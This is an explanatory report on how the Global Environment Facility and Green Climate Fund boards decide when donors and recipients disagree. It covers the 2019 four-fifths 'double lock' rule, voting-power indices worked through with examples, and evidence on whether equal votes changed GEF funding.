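A dispute in 2020 may show the chairs using this discretion, though the source is weak. Drive to Kerala (2020), a blog relaying a report by the news site Strat News Global, says that China objected to a project in Bhutan, that most Council members sided with Bhutan, and that the Council adopted the work program with a footnote recording China's objection. If this is accurate, the Council overruled a major power without a formal vote. China would have had little reason to demand one, since it could not have blocked the program without allies.

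Jakobeit, a Hamburg professor, thought the possibility of a vote influenced the Council's decisions. He quoted the political economist Ngaire Woods, who wrote in 1998 that members would reach consensus by keeping an informal tally of how a vote would go. Jakobeit thought this obliged the Council to take account of both donors and recipients, and gave developing countries a stronger sense that the fund was theirs. He noted that the Council had worked without major confrontations, and that disputes over governance had not held the fund back since its restructuring.

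This favourable verdict calls for caution. The German development ministry, which commissioned the paper, already wanted the World Bank to adopt double majorities for some decisions. Woods wrote when the restructured fund was only four years old, and she was describing what she expected to happen. Jakobeit's account of the GEF includes no decision that turned out differently because a vote was possible. Donors and recipients on the Council might equally have agreed because both wanted the projects to go ahead.

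Jakobeit saw that equal rights did not produce equal influence. Staff at the GEF and the World Bank told him that developing countries' representatives needed technical knowledge and good support to take full part, which not all of them had. The Council meets only twice a year, and by the time a proposal reaches it, others have usually defined the problem and narrowed the choices. A delegate from a small ministry who receives the papers four weeks before a meeting can object to the proposals but will rarely have helped shape them.

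Streck (2001), in *The Global Environment Facility*, listed "power asymmetries" among the fund's weaknesses but judged it favourably overall. She thought the GEF combined the advantages of the United Nations' rules with those of the World Bank and the IMF, and could in many ways serve as a model for international cooperation. Jakobeit quotes her as finding that rich and poor countries cooperated better there than in other forums.

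Pérez del Castillo's interviews, five years after Jakobeit's paper, help explain how donors could have more power even under a fair voting rule. Sixty-one percent of those he asked thought the GEF's system could reconcile different countries' interests. But 74 percent thought the donors' replenishment negotiations largely determined the strategies and priorities that the Council later adopted. The Council still had to approve the results, and donors insisted that this approval was not a formality. Most members on both sides regarded the donors' influence as inevitable, and recipients were unwilling to challenge it openly.

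The evaluation also mentions the decision to create the Resource Allocation Framework, the GEF's system at the time for dividing money among countries. Some people thought a minority had pushed it through without proper discussion. A formal vote would have required the support of 107 of the 177 member countries in 2009, or 112 countries at today's membership. Any Council member who thought the proposal lacked that support could have demanded a vote, but apparently nobody did.

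## How does the Green Climate Fund's board decide when its two halves disagree?

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects in developing countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions or help people adapt to a changing climate. Governments launched it in 2010 under the UN's climate convention, and it is the world's largest international climate fund. Its board is a parity board, like the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, with twelve members from developed countries and twelve from developing countries. Votes aren't weighted by how much each government pays. For its first years, the board had no voting procedure. Under a rule adopted in July 2019, a proposal can pass without consensus if four-fifths of the members who vote support it, unless four or more members from the same half vote against it.

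### When any member could stop a decision

Two co-chairs, one from each half, run the board's meetings. The fund's charter, the Governing Instrument of 2011, requires the board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where it has exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. Until the board agreed on that procedure, any member could block any decision. The objector did not have to give a reason, as one member complained in the Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019).

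Donors used this power against individual projects. In 2017 the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. In October 2018 the US member, Mathew Haarsager, blocked China's first funding request. Devex, a news site about international development, reported that he worried the money might pay for research and development. By then the United States had paid only $1 billion of the $3 billion it had promised, but it had the same veto as every other member.

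Some developing countries valued the veto too. One of their board members said in 2019 that they had far fewer resources to review the papers and often discovered a serious problem only at the meeting. A veto lets a delegate in that position stop a decision late in the meeting without first finding allies.

*Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports an argument among developing countries over how the board should settle disagreements. Saudi Arabia's Ayman Shasly told his fellow board members that a voting system would "do nothing but put you in an inferior position", because their own governments would influence how they voted. Ronald Jumeau of Seychelles, speaking for small island states, replied in effect that those states could not wait. He wanted the most efficient procedure because blocked decisions did the most harm to the countries waiting for money.

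### Five years without a rule

The argument over voting began in 2014, while the board was preparing its first round of fundraising. Developed-country members proposed linking votes to contributions, according to *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019), a report for Third World Network, a Malaysian advocacy group that opposes donor control of the fund. The United States had pledged $3 billion of a total of about $10.3 billion, so allocating votes purely by pledge would have given it 29 percent of them. Developing-country members rejected the idea outright, saying that the board was equal and every member had an equal say.

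The board then asked the fund's staff for options. In February 2015 the staff produced *Decision-Making Procedure for the Board in the Absence of Consensus*, which reviewed how other international funds and agencies vote. The question came back to the board that June and stayed open for four more years.

By July 2018 the money from the fund's first round was running short. The United States was withholding $2 billion, and falls in the pound and the euro had cost the fund about another $1 billion. The board met that month in Songdo, South Korea, and approved none of the projects before it, which were worth nearly $1 billion. *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over* (Arkin, 2018) reports that the developing-country co-chair, Paul Oquist of Nicaragua, was absent, and that arguments over replacing him and over the agenda took up almost half of the four-day meeting. The executive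 director, Howard Bamsey, resigned during the meeting.

Arkin traces the dispute to the fund's replenishment. Developed countries wanted to give the board a smaller role in the replenishment and tie it to a review of the fund's governance and policies. Developing countries accepted the review but feared that linking the two would make all future money conditional on it. They asked the board to approve projects while advisers worked on the text, but the developed countries refused. Zaheer Fakir, South Africa's board member, thought some donors were "no longer comfortable" with a board of equals.

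The two halves opposed each other as blocs at this meeting, and no voting rule that the board later considered would have let either half outvote the other. The meeting is therefore weak evidence that the fund needed a voting rule, though people later cited it as proof. A vote could have helped three months later, in October, when one member blocked the Chinese project. The board again failed to agree on a voting system at that meeting, and Oquist called the issue the "toughest nut to crack", as Climate Home News' *US-China trade war spills into Green Climate Fund* reports.

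### New money and a new rule

In 2019 the fund needed new pledges, which gave donors a bargaining advantage they lacked on the board. Bose writes that developed countries made their contributions conditional on a voting rule, and sources told Third World Network that the rule was "a condition" for replenishing the fund.

Third World Network had taken a side in the dispute, but other sources are consistent with its account. Sue Szabo, Canada's board member, said that senior leaders kept asking what the board was doing to fix its "governance challenge". According to a Green Climate Fund press release (2019), the British co-chair, Josceline Wheatley, said after the meeting that it had given good momentum to the replenishment. But Germany and Norway had promised to double their contributions before the members settled the rule, so not every donor set this condition.

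Developing-country members resented the pressure. *Summary Report of the 23rd Board Meeting of the Green Climate Fund* (Miranda-Balba, 2019) quotes Shasly as repeating that "conditionalities for contributions are unacceptable". Wael Aboulmagd of Egypt saw little evidence that the lack of a voting rule was the fund's main problem, and said that developing countries were negotiating because the charter required it. But they also had their own reason to want a rule, since China had just lost a project to a single member's veto. Reinaldo Salgado of Brazil agreed with Aboulmagd that the lack of a rule was not the main problem, but he also opposed letting one member veto decisions.

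Wheatley and his Sudanese co-chair, Nagmeldin Goutbi Elhassan Mahmoud, proposed that a decision should need two-thirds of the whole board and two-thirds of each half. The first requirement was redundant, because any decision with two-thirds of each half would also have two-thirds of the whole board. Members responded by proposing other thresholds, shown here as they would work if all 24 members voted.

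| Proposal | Yes votes needed | Noes from one half that would block |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs: two-thirds of the board and of each half | 16, with 8 from each half | 5 |
| United States: 75 percent of the board | 18 | 7 |
| One member's proposal: 19 votes | 19 | 6 |
| Another member's proposal: four-fifths of the board and of each half | 20, with 10 from each half | 3 |
| Rule adopted | 20, with at least 9 from each half | 4 |

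The member who suggested a threshold of 19 votes pointed out that even if all twelve members of one half agreed, they would still need seven votes from the other half, which is a majority of it. Aboulmagd wanted any three members of a half to be able to block a policy decision. China and France both preferred a lower threshold, so the disagreement was not simply between donors and recipients.

On the last night, the co-chairs sent eight members out of the room to settle the dispute. Four came from developed countries (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) and four from developing ones (Armenia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Uruguay). They agreed at about three in the morning on 9 July. The group included Egypt and Saudi Arabia, two of the last hold-outs, but nobody from the least developed countries or the small island states.

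The adopted rule made decisions easier to block than the co-chairs' proposal would have. Under the proposed two-thirds rule, blocking a decision would have taken five objectors from the same half, so even four from each half could have been outvoted. Under the adopted rule, any five objectors can block a decision, and so can four from the same half.

### Twenty votes, and no four noes from one half

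Under the rule in an annex to the fund's report, a proposal passes if at least four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless at least four members from the same half vote against it. Wheatley called this a "double lock".

During the debate a member asked whether four-fifths meant 19 votes or 20, and the co-chairs said the fund's lawyers could answer. Four-fifths of 24 is 19.2, and the rule requires "at least" four-fifths, so a proposal needs 20 votes.

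| Yes votes, developed | Yes votes, developing | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 21 | Passes |
| 11 | 9 | 20 | Passes |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Passes |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | Fails: four noes from one half |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | Fails: short of four-fifths |

Five no votes always block a proposal because they leave only 19 yes votes, which is one too few. When every member votes, three no votes are never enough to block it, so the clause about the two halves matters only when exactly four members vote no and all four are from the same half. If three donors and one recipient object, the proposal passes.

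With 20 to 23 members voting, the rule works as it does with a full board. With 19 voting, a proposal needs 16 yes votes, so any four noes block it, whichever half they come from. One member worried about attendance because the board often took decisions on the last afternoon of a meeting. By then some members, often those from developing countries, had already left to catch flights and could not cast one of the four noes needed to block a proposal.

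Abstaining can also be risky for a half that wants to block a proposal. Suppose all twelve developed-country members vote yes, three developing-country members vote no and the other nine abstain. If "present and voting" excludes abstentions, as it usually does, twelve of fifteen is exactly the required four-fifths, and the proposal passes without any yes votes from developing countries. The Multilateral Fund's rule would prevent this because it requires a majority of the votes cast in each group. The Green Climate Fund's rule protects each half only if at least four of its members are willing to vote no. They would have to do so publicly, since the meeting report normally records how each member voted.

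The board also had to specify who decides whether a vote may take place, which the Multilateral Fund's rules leave open. The two co-chairs decide jointly, after consulting all members. They consider how much discussion there has been, whether earlier meetings failed to agree, how many members still object and how urgent the matter is. Some members had wanted an objective checklist instead, so that they would not have to trust whoever was co-chair. Each half of the board supplies one co-chair, and since the two must act together, either can apparently keep a proposal from reaching a vote.

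If a member objects to the co-chairs' ruling, the board votes on it, and the ruling stands only if four-fifths vote for it. The co-chairs must then put to the vote the version of the proposal they judge to have had the most support. This stops them from putting forward their own text to suit one side.

### What the board may not vote on

Consensus remains the only way to decide several matters, so each member still has a veto over them. They are:

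- any policy on financial instruments or terms that shuts particular developing countries out of some of them
- changes to the voting procedure or to the board's rules of procedure
- changes to the fund's arrangements with the Conference of the Parties, the annual meeting of the climate convention's members, and decisions that conflict with those arrangements
- decisions taken by correspondence between meetings, unless the rules of procedure allow a vote
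- the choice or relocation of the headquarters
- the termination of the fund
- any contributions policy that lets donors restrict their money to certain regions or sectors

Developing countries fought hardest for the first of these. Salgado said that some of the same donors had denied grants to a group of developing countries at other institutions and had not regarded this as a question of eligibility. An earlier draft mentioned eligibility, but the final wording leaves it out and refers to financial instruments and terms. A country that can get a loan from the fund but not a grant is eligible in one sense, but it may not be able to afford the project without a grant.

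A statement that the co-chairs read into the record limits this protection to provisions that "explicitly prevent" a country's access. The board could probably still vote through a policy that excludes poor countries in practice without naming them, such as one that makes grants depend on a level of financial reporting they rarely reach.

The board cannot approve earmarked contributions by a vote, which restricts donors. Otherwise, they could have tried to win over enough recipients to let each contributor choose where its money went. Because the board also cannot amend the procedure by a vote, a single developing country can keep the equal board from becoming one where donors decide separately.

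The board has a separate procedure for when it can't agree on the appointment of an official such as the executive director. Members vote by secret ballot, dropping the least popular candidate after each round, until someone has two-thirds of the ballots. In 2019 the board still had to confirm the winner by consensus, so a single member could undo the result, which one member called contradictory. The board changed this in the Green Climate Fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to* (2022), and the ordinary four-fifths vote now applies if a member still refuses to accept the winner after further talks.

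### One seat for 47 countries

Just before the board adopted the rule, Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia asked to have an objection recorded. He held the single seat shared by the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, then 47 countries. Until that night, any board member could block a decision alone. Under the new rule, Sokan would need three other developing-country members to vote with him, or four others if some came from the developed-country half. He said that blocking a decision would take his group four times the effort and would now depend on the goodwill of others.

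His arithmetic is right. The small islands also have one seat and lost as much. A regional group with three seats still needs one ally. A large donor government lost its individual veto too, but it can look for three partners among eleven other developed countries, whose interests are often close to its own. As Climate Home News observed, the developing half is more diverse, and China's interests differ from Chad's.

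Whether the change was bad for the poorest countries depends on how often they would want to block something. Most projects the board considers send money to developing countries, and the vetoes of 2017 and 2018 came from donors. A country waiting for a grant benefits when no single donor can block it, which is why Jumeau supported the change even though the islands would lose their own veto. Losing the veto matters more when the board votes on policies. If the board changed its accreditation rules to suit donors and large middle-income countries, the members for the least developed countries and the small islands could vote no together and still lose. Splitting the votes equally between the two halves gives the poorest countries little protection against a majority that includes most of their own half.

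### The votes so far

The board has voted at least three times under the procedure. The first vote, in November 2019, was on a $100 million loan to a fund in China's Shandong province, very probably the project that the United States had blocked a year before. Third World Network reports that 19 members voted in favour, the United States and Japan voted against, and Australia abstained. The abstention did not count, so 17 yes votes out of 21 were enough. At the same meeting, the United States objected to a project in Palestine but did not block it.

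In July 2024 the board voted on project FP239, a $151 million programme of loans and grants for farming and food supply in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and South Sudan, proposed by the African Development Bank. Sweden wanted studies of the region's political fragility before any money went out, and members from Mali and the Gambia objected that the conditions were unrealistic. They settled that dispute by negotiation. GCFWatch's *UPDATES* (2024), written by civil society observers, reports that the US member still objected because American policy forbids support for countries involved in human trafficking. The co-chair declared that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted and asked the members one by one for their votes. The official decision, published with the Green Climate Fund's *Appointment of an external auditor for the financial statements for 2024–2026*, records 23 votes in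 favour, one against and no abstentions.

In both votes, as the reformers of 2019 had promised, a project that almost everyone supported went ahead over the objection of one or two donors, including the United States, which withdrew from the fund in January 2026. Neither vote tested what happens when developed and developing countries oppose each other.

The vote that did so was about procedure. In June 2021 the two halves could not agree on a policy for measuring the results of the fund's projects. *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* (Bose, 2021) describes four days of argument. Haarsager asked the co-chairs, now from France and Mexico, to rule that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted, which would have allowed a vote on the policy. The co-chairs sent three members from each half to talk, then ruled that efforts were not yet exhausted. Developed-country members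 objected to the ruling.

The fund's lawyers advised that members could challenge the ruling that consensus was still possible and they should keep talking, just as they could challenge one that allowed a vote. The co-chairs therefore put the ruling to the board. Twelve members supported it, eight opposed it and four abstained. Twelve of twenty is 60 percent, short of the four-fifths needed, so the ruling failed. The board still could not move to a vote, because nobody had ruled that members should stop talking, and such a ruling would also have needed four-fifths support if challenged.

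Aboulmagd, speaking for the African members, called the outcome absurd and blamed the lawyers. He had helped negotiate the procedure two years earlier, and he insisted that the negotiators meant the challenge to apply only when the co-chairs ruled that consensus had failed. His reading makes better sense of the text, since a four-fifths test for continuing a discussion has no obvious purpose. But on either reading, the policy itself could not have passed by a vote if four members of one half had voted against it.

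The French co-chair, Jean-Christophe Donnellier, concluded that the board was divided and sent the small group back to work. The group reached a compromise, and the board adopted the policy by consensus on the last day.

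## How much can one state block or push through under each rule?

Four no votes from one side will block a proposal on either parity board, although each side has seven members on the Multilateral Fund's committee and twelve on the Green Climate Fund's board. In the GEF, blocking a proposal takes 75 countries or perhaps three large donors. These numbers are hard to compare because they don't measure how often one member's vote would decide the result. Voting theorists calculate that by listing every possible combination of yes and no votes and counting those in which one member could change the outcome by switching its vote.

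### Four measures and three states

Suppose states A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. Of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, it passes in three: A with B, A with C, and all three together. Theorists call a yes vote a *swing* if changing it to no would defeat the proposal. A has three swings because the proposal can't pass without its vote. B has one, when it votes yes with A alone, and so does C.

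In the table, n is the number of members, 2ⁿ the number of combinations, w the number that pass, and s the number of swings a member has.

| Measure | Formula | State A | State B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body's power to act | w / 2ⁿ | 3/8 for the whole body | 3/8 for the whole body |
| Member's power to prevent action | s / w | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Member's power to initiate action | s / (2ⁿ − w) | 3/5 | 1/5 |
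| Banzhaf measure | s / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A member's power to prevent is the share of passing vote combinations that it could have blocked by changing its vote. Its power to initiate is the share of failing combinations that it could have made pass by changing its vote. The Banzhaf measure is the share of all combinations of the other members' votes in which this member's vote decides the result. Member A can veto any proposal but cannot pass one alone, and B has no more power than C despite having more votes.

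John Banzhaf published his measure in 1965, and the sociologist James Coleman devised the other three. Leech (2002) complains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* that many writers treat Coleman's measures as mere restatements of Banzhaf's. The powers to prevent and to initiate equal the Banzhaf measure only when exactly half of all combinations pass. Under stricter rules the two powers differ, and the Banzhaf measure, their harmonic mean, does not show the difference.

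When governments designed the IMF, the United States held 33 percent of the votes and wanted major decisions to require 80 percent, so that it could block them. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that this would limit the changes the Americans could make as much as it protected them from unwanted ones. In Coleman's terms, the United States was giving up power to initiate in return for power to prevent.

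The IMF now requires 85 percent of the vote for some decisions, which gives the United States a veto over them. Leech argues in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* that the United States would gain influence if simple majorities decided everything. That change would suit a government that mainly wants the IMF to act, but the United States kept its veto because it did not trust the IMF when it was new.

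### Counting the votes on the parity boards

For the two parity boards, assume that every member votes and that all combinations are equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin.

If each of the Multilateral Fund's fourteen members votes yes or no, there are 16,384 possible combinations of votes. A proposal needs at least ten yes votes, and 1,471 combinations meet that threshold: 1,001 with exactly ten, 364 with eleven, 91 with twelve, 14 with thirteen and one with fourteen. The rule also requires a majority in each group of seven, which excludes combinations with seven yes votes from one group and three from the other. There are 35 ways to choose the three members, and either group may be the divided one, so this removes 70 combinations. The remaining 1,401, or 8.6 percent of all combinations, pass the proposal.

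A recipient such as Lesotho can be decisive in two kinds of combination. In the first, exactly ten members vote yes, including Lesotho. The other nine can come from the remaining thirteen members in 715 ways, but 50 of these fail the group test, leaving 665. In the second, all seven donors and exactly four recipients, including Lesotho, vote yes. The proposal then has eleven votes, but without Lesotho it would lose its majority among recipients. This adds 20 combinations, for a total of 685 swings. Lesotho's power to prevent action is therefore 685/1,401, or 49 percent, and the United States has the same power.

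The Green Climate Fund's 24 board members can vote yes or no in 16,777,216 combinations. A proposal can pass only if no more than four members vote no, which is the case in 12,951 combinations. In 990 of those, four noes all come from the same half of the board and block the proposal. It passes in the other 11,961, which is 0.07 percent of all combinations, or about one in 1,400.

A member voting yes is decisive in 8,030 combinations in which four others vote no, not all from the same half, because its switch would make a fifth no. It is also decisive in 165 combinations in which only three others vote no, all from its own half. That makes 8,195 swings out of the 11,961 combinations in which a motion passes, so its power to prevent is 69 percent.

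The same method gives results for rules that the two funds considered or could have had.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Body's power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund: plain two-thirds | 1,471 | 9.0% | 49% | 4.8% |
| Multilateral Fund: actual rule | 1,401 | 8.6% | 49% | 4.6% |
| Green Climate Fund: consensus only | 1 | under 0.00001% | 100% | under 0.00001% |
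| Green Climate Fund: co-chairs' proposal of 2019 | 630,436 | 3.8% | 42% | 1.6% |
| Green Climate Fund: actual rule | 11,961 | 0.07% | 69% | 0.05% |

The co-chairs' proposal, which required two-thirds of each half, would have let about 53 times as many combinations pass as the adopted rule does. By this measure, the members who negotiated through the night in 2019 kept much more of their old veto than the co-chairs had offered.

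The calculation treats members of a parity board as interchangeable, so every member gets the same score, including Lesotho and the United States. It therefore cannot capture Jeremiah Sokan's complaint that blocking had become harder for the least developed countries than for other groups.

### What the group count adds

On the Multilateral Fund's committee, 1,471 combinations of votes would pass under a plain two-thirds rule. Requiring a majority in each group removes only 70 of them, less than 5 percent. The requirement adds little because the seats are divided equally, so neither group has the ten votes needed to pass a decision alone. If the seats had been divided ten to four, the larger group could have met a plain two-thirds requirement on its own.

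Treating every vote as a coin toss understates the clause's importance, because groups rarely vote together by chance. All seven recipients would vote yes in only one case in 128. In real negotiations, developing countries often agree on a position beforehand. If all seven recipients support a proposal and only the donors toss coins, it passes in 99 of 128 cases under a plain two-thirds rule but in 64 under the actual rule, so the clause blocks more than a third of the proposals that would otherwise pass.

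The effect is greater on the Green Climate Fund's board. If all twelve developing-country members vote yes and each of the other twelve is equally likely to vote yes or no, 794 of the 4,096 possible combinations of votes pass under a plain four-fifths rule, but only 299 pass under the actual rule. The clause matters most when one side is united and the other is divided, which is when the divided side most needs protection.

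Agreeing in advance how to vote can also make a board more likely to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, observed that coalitions can raise or lower a body's power to act, depending on how strict their internal rules are. If the seven recipients on the Multilateral Fund's committee vote as a bloc, the share of possible vote combinations that pass rises from 8.6 to 25 percent.

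### The GEF and the limits of an index

Nobody appears to have published these measures for the GEF's double weighted majority. Calculating them exactly would require each donor's cumulative contributions, but the chance of passing the test that counts countries is easy to estimate. If each of 186 countries decided its vote by coin toss, at least the required 112 would vote yes about once in 300 tries. A proposal must also pass the test that counts contributions, so its overall chance of passing can be no higher than that.

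A country that pays nothing would be decisive in at most about 22 percent of the combinations of votes that pass. That figure is implausibly high for one country among 186, because the calculation treats each vote as a coin toss. Coin tosses rarely produce the 112 yes votes needed, and when they do, they seldom produce many more, so each supporter looks indispensable. A real proposal popular enough to win 112 countries might well win 170.

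*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) calculates each country's share of all the swings on the IMF's Board of Governors. A swing is a case in which one country could change the outcome by changing its vote. When decisions need half the votes, the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes but 23.26 percent of the swings, so by this measure its voting share understates its influence.

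When decisions need 85 percent, however, the United States and Japan each have 2.90 percent of the swings, even though only the United States can block such a decision alone. Japan has 6.14 percent of the votes, which is too few. Coleman's power to prevent would also be close to 100 percent for both, because they have practically the same number of swings. Adding up the votes is therefore a better way to find out who has a veto than consulting the index.

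Different indices can also produce very different results. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a member turns a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in random order. Petróczy compares it with the Banzhaf index for one voter with 20 percent of the votes and 300 small voters sharing the rest, with half the votes needed to pass. The large voter has 99.89 percent of the power under Banzhaf and 24.92 percent under Shapley–Shubik. The GEF has a similar mix of a few large donors and many countries with no votes by contribution, so any single figure for a donor's power would depend heavily on the index chosen.

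Coleman rejected the Shapley–Shubik index because it treats voting as a contest over a prize that the winners divide. He thought most voting bodies decide on actions whose effects on each member are already fixed. A fund's board makes both kinds of decision. Its rules on eligible costs apply to everyone, but approving a list of projects also divides money, and members can trade support for each other's projects.

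Coleman's measures are more informative about rules that let a minority act. He gave the example of a fire alarm, which anyone can pull without the others' consent. The GEF comes close to this by letting any four of its 32 Council members send a project back for review. There are 5,489 combinations in which fewer than four members ask for a review, and in 4,495 of them a given member could bring the number to four. Each member's power to initiate a review is therefore 82 percent, and its power to prevent one is practically zero.

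### States do not toss coins

These calculations treat each vote as a coin toss, but governments have interests, allies and instructions. The Green Climate Fund's board approved its East African food programme in 2024 by 23 votes to one. With coin tosses, at least 23 of the 24 members would vote yes in 25 of the 16.8 million possible combinations of votes. The board also approves far more than the one proposal in 1,400 that would pass by coin toss, usually without a vote.

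Leech replies that random voting is "not a behavioural assumption" but reflects each member's right to vote either way, so the result describes the rule and not the current governments. Coleman likewise said that his analysis gave no basis for predicting behaviour, though it could be a useful input to a prediction. This defence is fair, but it means the 49 percent figure is not the chance that Lesotho will actually block a decision.

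To test how much the results depend on treating votes as fair coin tosses, suppose instead that each member independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting a proposal, perhaps because the staff have already removed the unpopular parts.

| | Coin toss: proposals that pass | Coin toss: power to prevent | 90% support: proposals that pass | 90% support: power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | 8.6% | 49% | 99% | 3% |
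| Green Climate Fund | 0.07% | 69% | 90% | 13% |
| Green Climate Fund, consensus only | under 0.00001% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

The percentages differ greatly between the two assumptions, but under both, one member can block the most under consensus, less on the Green Climate Fund's board, and the least on the Multilateral Fund's committee. This ranking is more useful than any single percentage. With the loaded coins, which represent fairly popular proposals, the 2019 reform would raise the share that passes from 8 to 90 percent if nobody gave way in negotiations.

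Other researchers have replaced the coin tosses with estimates of which countries are likely to side with each other. Petróczy describes work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who estimated alliances on the IMF's executive board from political and economic ties and regional proximity. They found that for decisions needing 85 percent of the vote, the constituency led by the Netherlands was more powerful than the United States. These estimates can capture alliances that coin tosses miss, but the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about who will cooperate.

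### Bargaining over a vote that never happens

A second objection is that the rules may not matter because these bodies rarely or never vote, but delegates who never vote may still keep the informal tally that Woods described. Keynes wrote in 1943 that voting power was "not likely to prove important" in practice, and that an organization voting about everything would soon break down. Jakobeit reports that the GEF's chairs took up this advice. Keynes had also argued hard over the IMF's threshold, which is consistent with his advice if delegates keep such a tally.

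Proposals for a double majority at the IMF rely on this kind of bargaining. Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme (2005) noted that the G7, a group of seven rich countries, held just over 45 percent of the votes and needed the support of only one more director to pass a decision. If decisions also required the support of half the member countries, the G7 would have a reason to seek allies among Africa's many states. This argument depends only on whose support the G7 would need, so it doesn't have to assume that states vote at random.

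The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, likewise expects a double majority to let creditors keep a veto while giving developing countries some "positive power". To test this, suppose state A has 60 percent of the votes and states B and C have 20 percent each. Under a simple majority, A decides everything. Also requiring two of the three states to agree preserves A's veto and raises B's and C's power to initiate from zero to 20 percent each, but it reduces the number of combinations of states that can pass a decision from four in eight to three.

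Strand and Rapkin (2005), in *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure*, simulated a double majority rule on the IMF's executive board and found, as they expected, that developing countries would gain voting power. The size of any gain depends on what is counted for the second majority. The Bretton Woods Project (2014), which monitors the IMF and World Bank, warned that counting board seats instead of member countries would still leave advanced economies with 50 percent of that count.

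On the parity boards, an informal tally also shows where bargaining will concentrate. When only four recipients are blocking a proposal, its supporters need to win over just one of them and will probably choose whichever asks for least.

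## Have equal votes changed what the funds do?

If recipients have real power over a fund, it should pay for more of what they want than it did when donors ran it alone. The GEF is the best test because governments changed its voting rules in 1994 but kept its purpose. Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011), in *Principles or Principals?*, compared its projects before and after the change. They expected large differences and found few. They called the paper an early draft and do not appear to have published a final version.

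### The GEF before and after 1994

In the pilot phase, donor governments ran the GEF. Twenty-one joined at the start and made decisions by consensus at meetings twice a year, but the World Bank and two UN agencies could start individual projects without asking them. Developing countries distrusted the Bank and wanted a new fund in which every country had one vote. Instead, they got the double weighted majority and a Council that approves every project costing more than a million dollars.

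Marcoux and colleagues assumed that donors mainly want global benefits, such as lower carbon emissions, while recipients prefer help with economic growth and with local problems such as dirty water and eroding soil. If equal votes strengthen recipients, they should win more money for growth and local problems, and the World Bank should lose work to the UN agencies, where each country has one vote. Corrupt governments should also do better than before, because donors worry more than recipients about whether a government will misuse the money.

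To test these predictions, the researchers classified every GEF project from 1991 to 2008 by its likely effect on the environment. They counted all projects up to 1995 as the work of the old system because projects often take two years to develop. Their "dirty" category covers projects that do more environmental harm than good, such as farming schemes and power lines. The GEF sometimes joins such projects to reduce the damage.

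| Measure | Predicted change | 1991–1995 | 1996–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty projects, as a share of all projects | Rise | 5% | 4% |
| Projects on local environmental problems, as a share of all projects | Rise | about 20% | about 25% |
| The same projects' share of the money | Rise | 24% | 17% |
| Projects run by the World Bank alone, as a share of all projects | Fall | 30% | 19% |
| The same projects' share of the money | Fall | 39.1% | 38.9% |

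Only two of the five measures clearly moved as predicted, and both count projects instead of money. The GEF spent $2.50 on global environmental problems for every dollar it spent on local ones in the early period, and $4.03 later. The theory implied that this ratio would fall. The World Bank's share of the money hardly changed. Its share of the projects fell, but seven more agencies had joined by 2001 and would have reduced that share anyway.

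The evidence on dirty projects fits the theory better when measured in dollars. According to the paper's totals, these projects' share of funding rose from about 4 percent in the early period (about $40 million of $916 million) to about 7.5 percent later ($468 million of $6.2 billion). But the marked increase began only in 2003, nine years after recipients gained their votes, so something else may have caused it.

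Marcoux and colleagues also compared aid received as a share of GDP across 104 countries, adjusting for income and pollution. In the early period, each one-point worsening on a corruption scale was associated with about $36 less aid per million dollars of GDP. In the later period the reduction was about $40, although the theory predicted a smaller one. The later estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero. It therefore doesn't show that the fund became stricter, but it also gives no sign that recipients made the fund more lenient.

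### Why so little changed

The researchers concluded that donors' interests still explained what the GEF did. Another explanation is that the new rule gave recipients mostly what Coleman calls the power to prevent action, while the predicted changes required the power to initiate it. Recipients can block a decision, but to move money from carbon emissions to clean water they have to get a proposal adopted, and donors who provide just over 40 percent of contributions can stop that. If each side can veto what the other wants, a fund will often keep doing what it did before.

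Recipients may also have blocked projects that never appeared in the data. Staff at the GEF and its agencies hear from governments while designing projects and routinely drop some before the Council sees them. A list of approved projects cannot show how many of the dropped ones recipients disliked.

The study also lacks a comparison group. *Environmental and climate finance in a new world* (Marcoux, Parks and colleagues, 2013) found that environmental aid in general had increasingly focused on global problems. The GEF's money might have shifted even further toward those problems without the recipients' veto.

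Comparing the GEF with donor-controlled institutions is also difficult because their charters differ. The 2011 paper cites earlier work by Hicks and colleagues, who found that up to 1999 the GEF did more for the global environment, and less harm, than any other multilateral donor. It therefore funded greener projects than banks where rich countries had most of the power, even though its recipients supposedly cared less about such projects. The likeliest reason is that its charter ties its grants to global environmental benefits. A better test would compare how a board with equal voting and a donor-controlled board treat similar projects under similar charters, but nobody appears to have done this.

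### What recipients did win

Recipients have won better access and better terms more often than a larger share of the money. Six of the seven agencies that joined the GEF between 1999 and 2001 gave developing countries more say than the World Bank did. A ministry that disliked dealing with the World Bank could take its project to the African Development Bank or the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization instead.

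Recipients had also asked from the beginning for money to fight desertification. The GEF first committed money to degraded land in 2003, more than six years after the UN's desertification treaty took effect. By contrast, it began funding work on persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived toxic chemicals, three years before the treaty on them took effect. Marcoux and colleagues suspected that donors had found ways to delay what recipients wanted.

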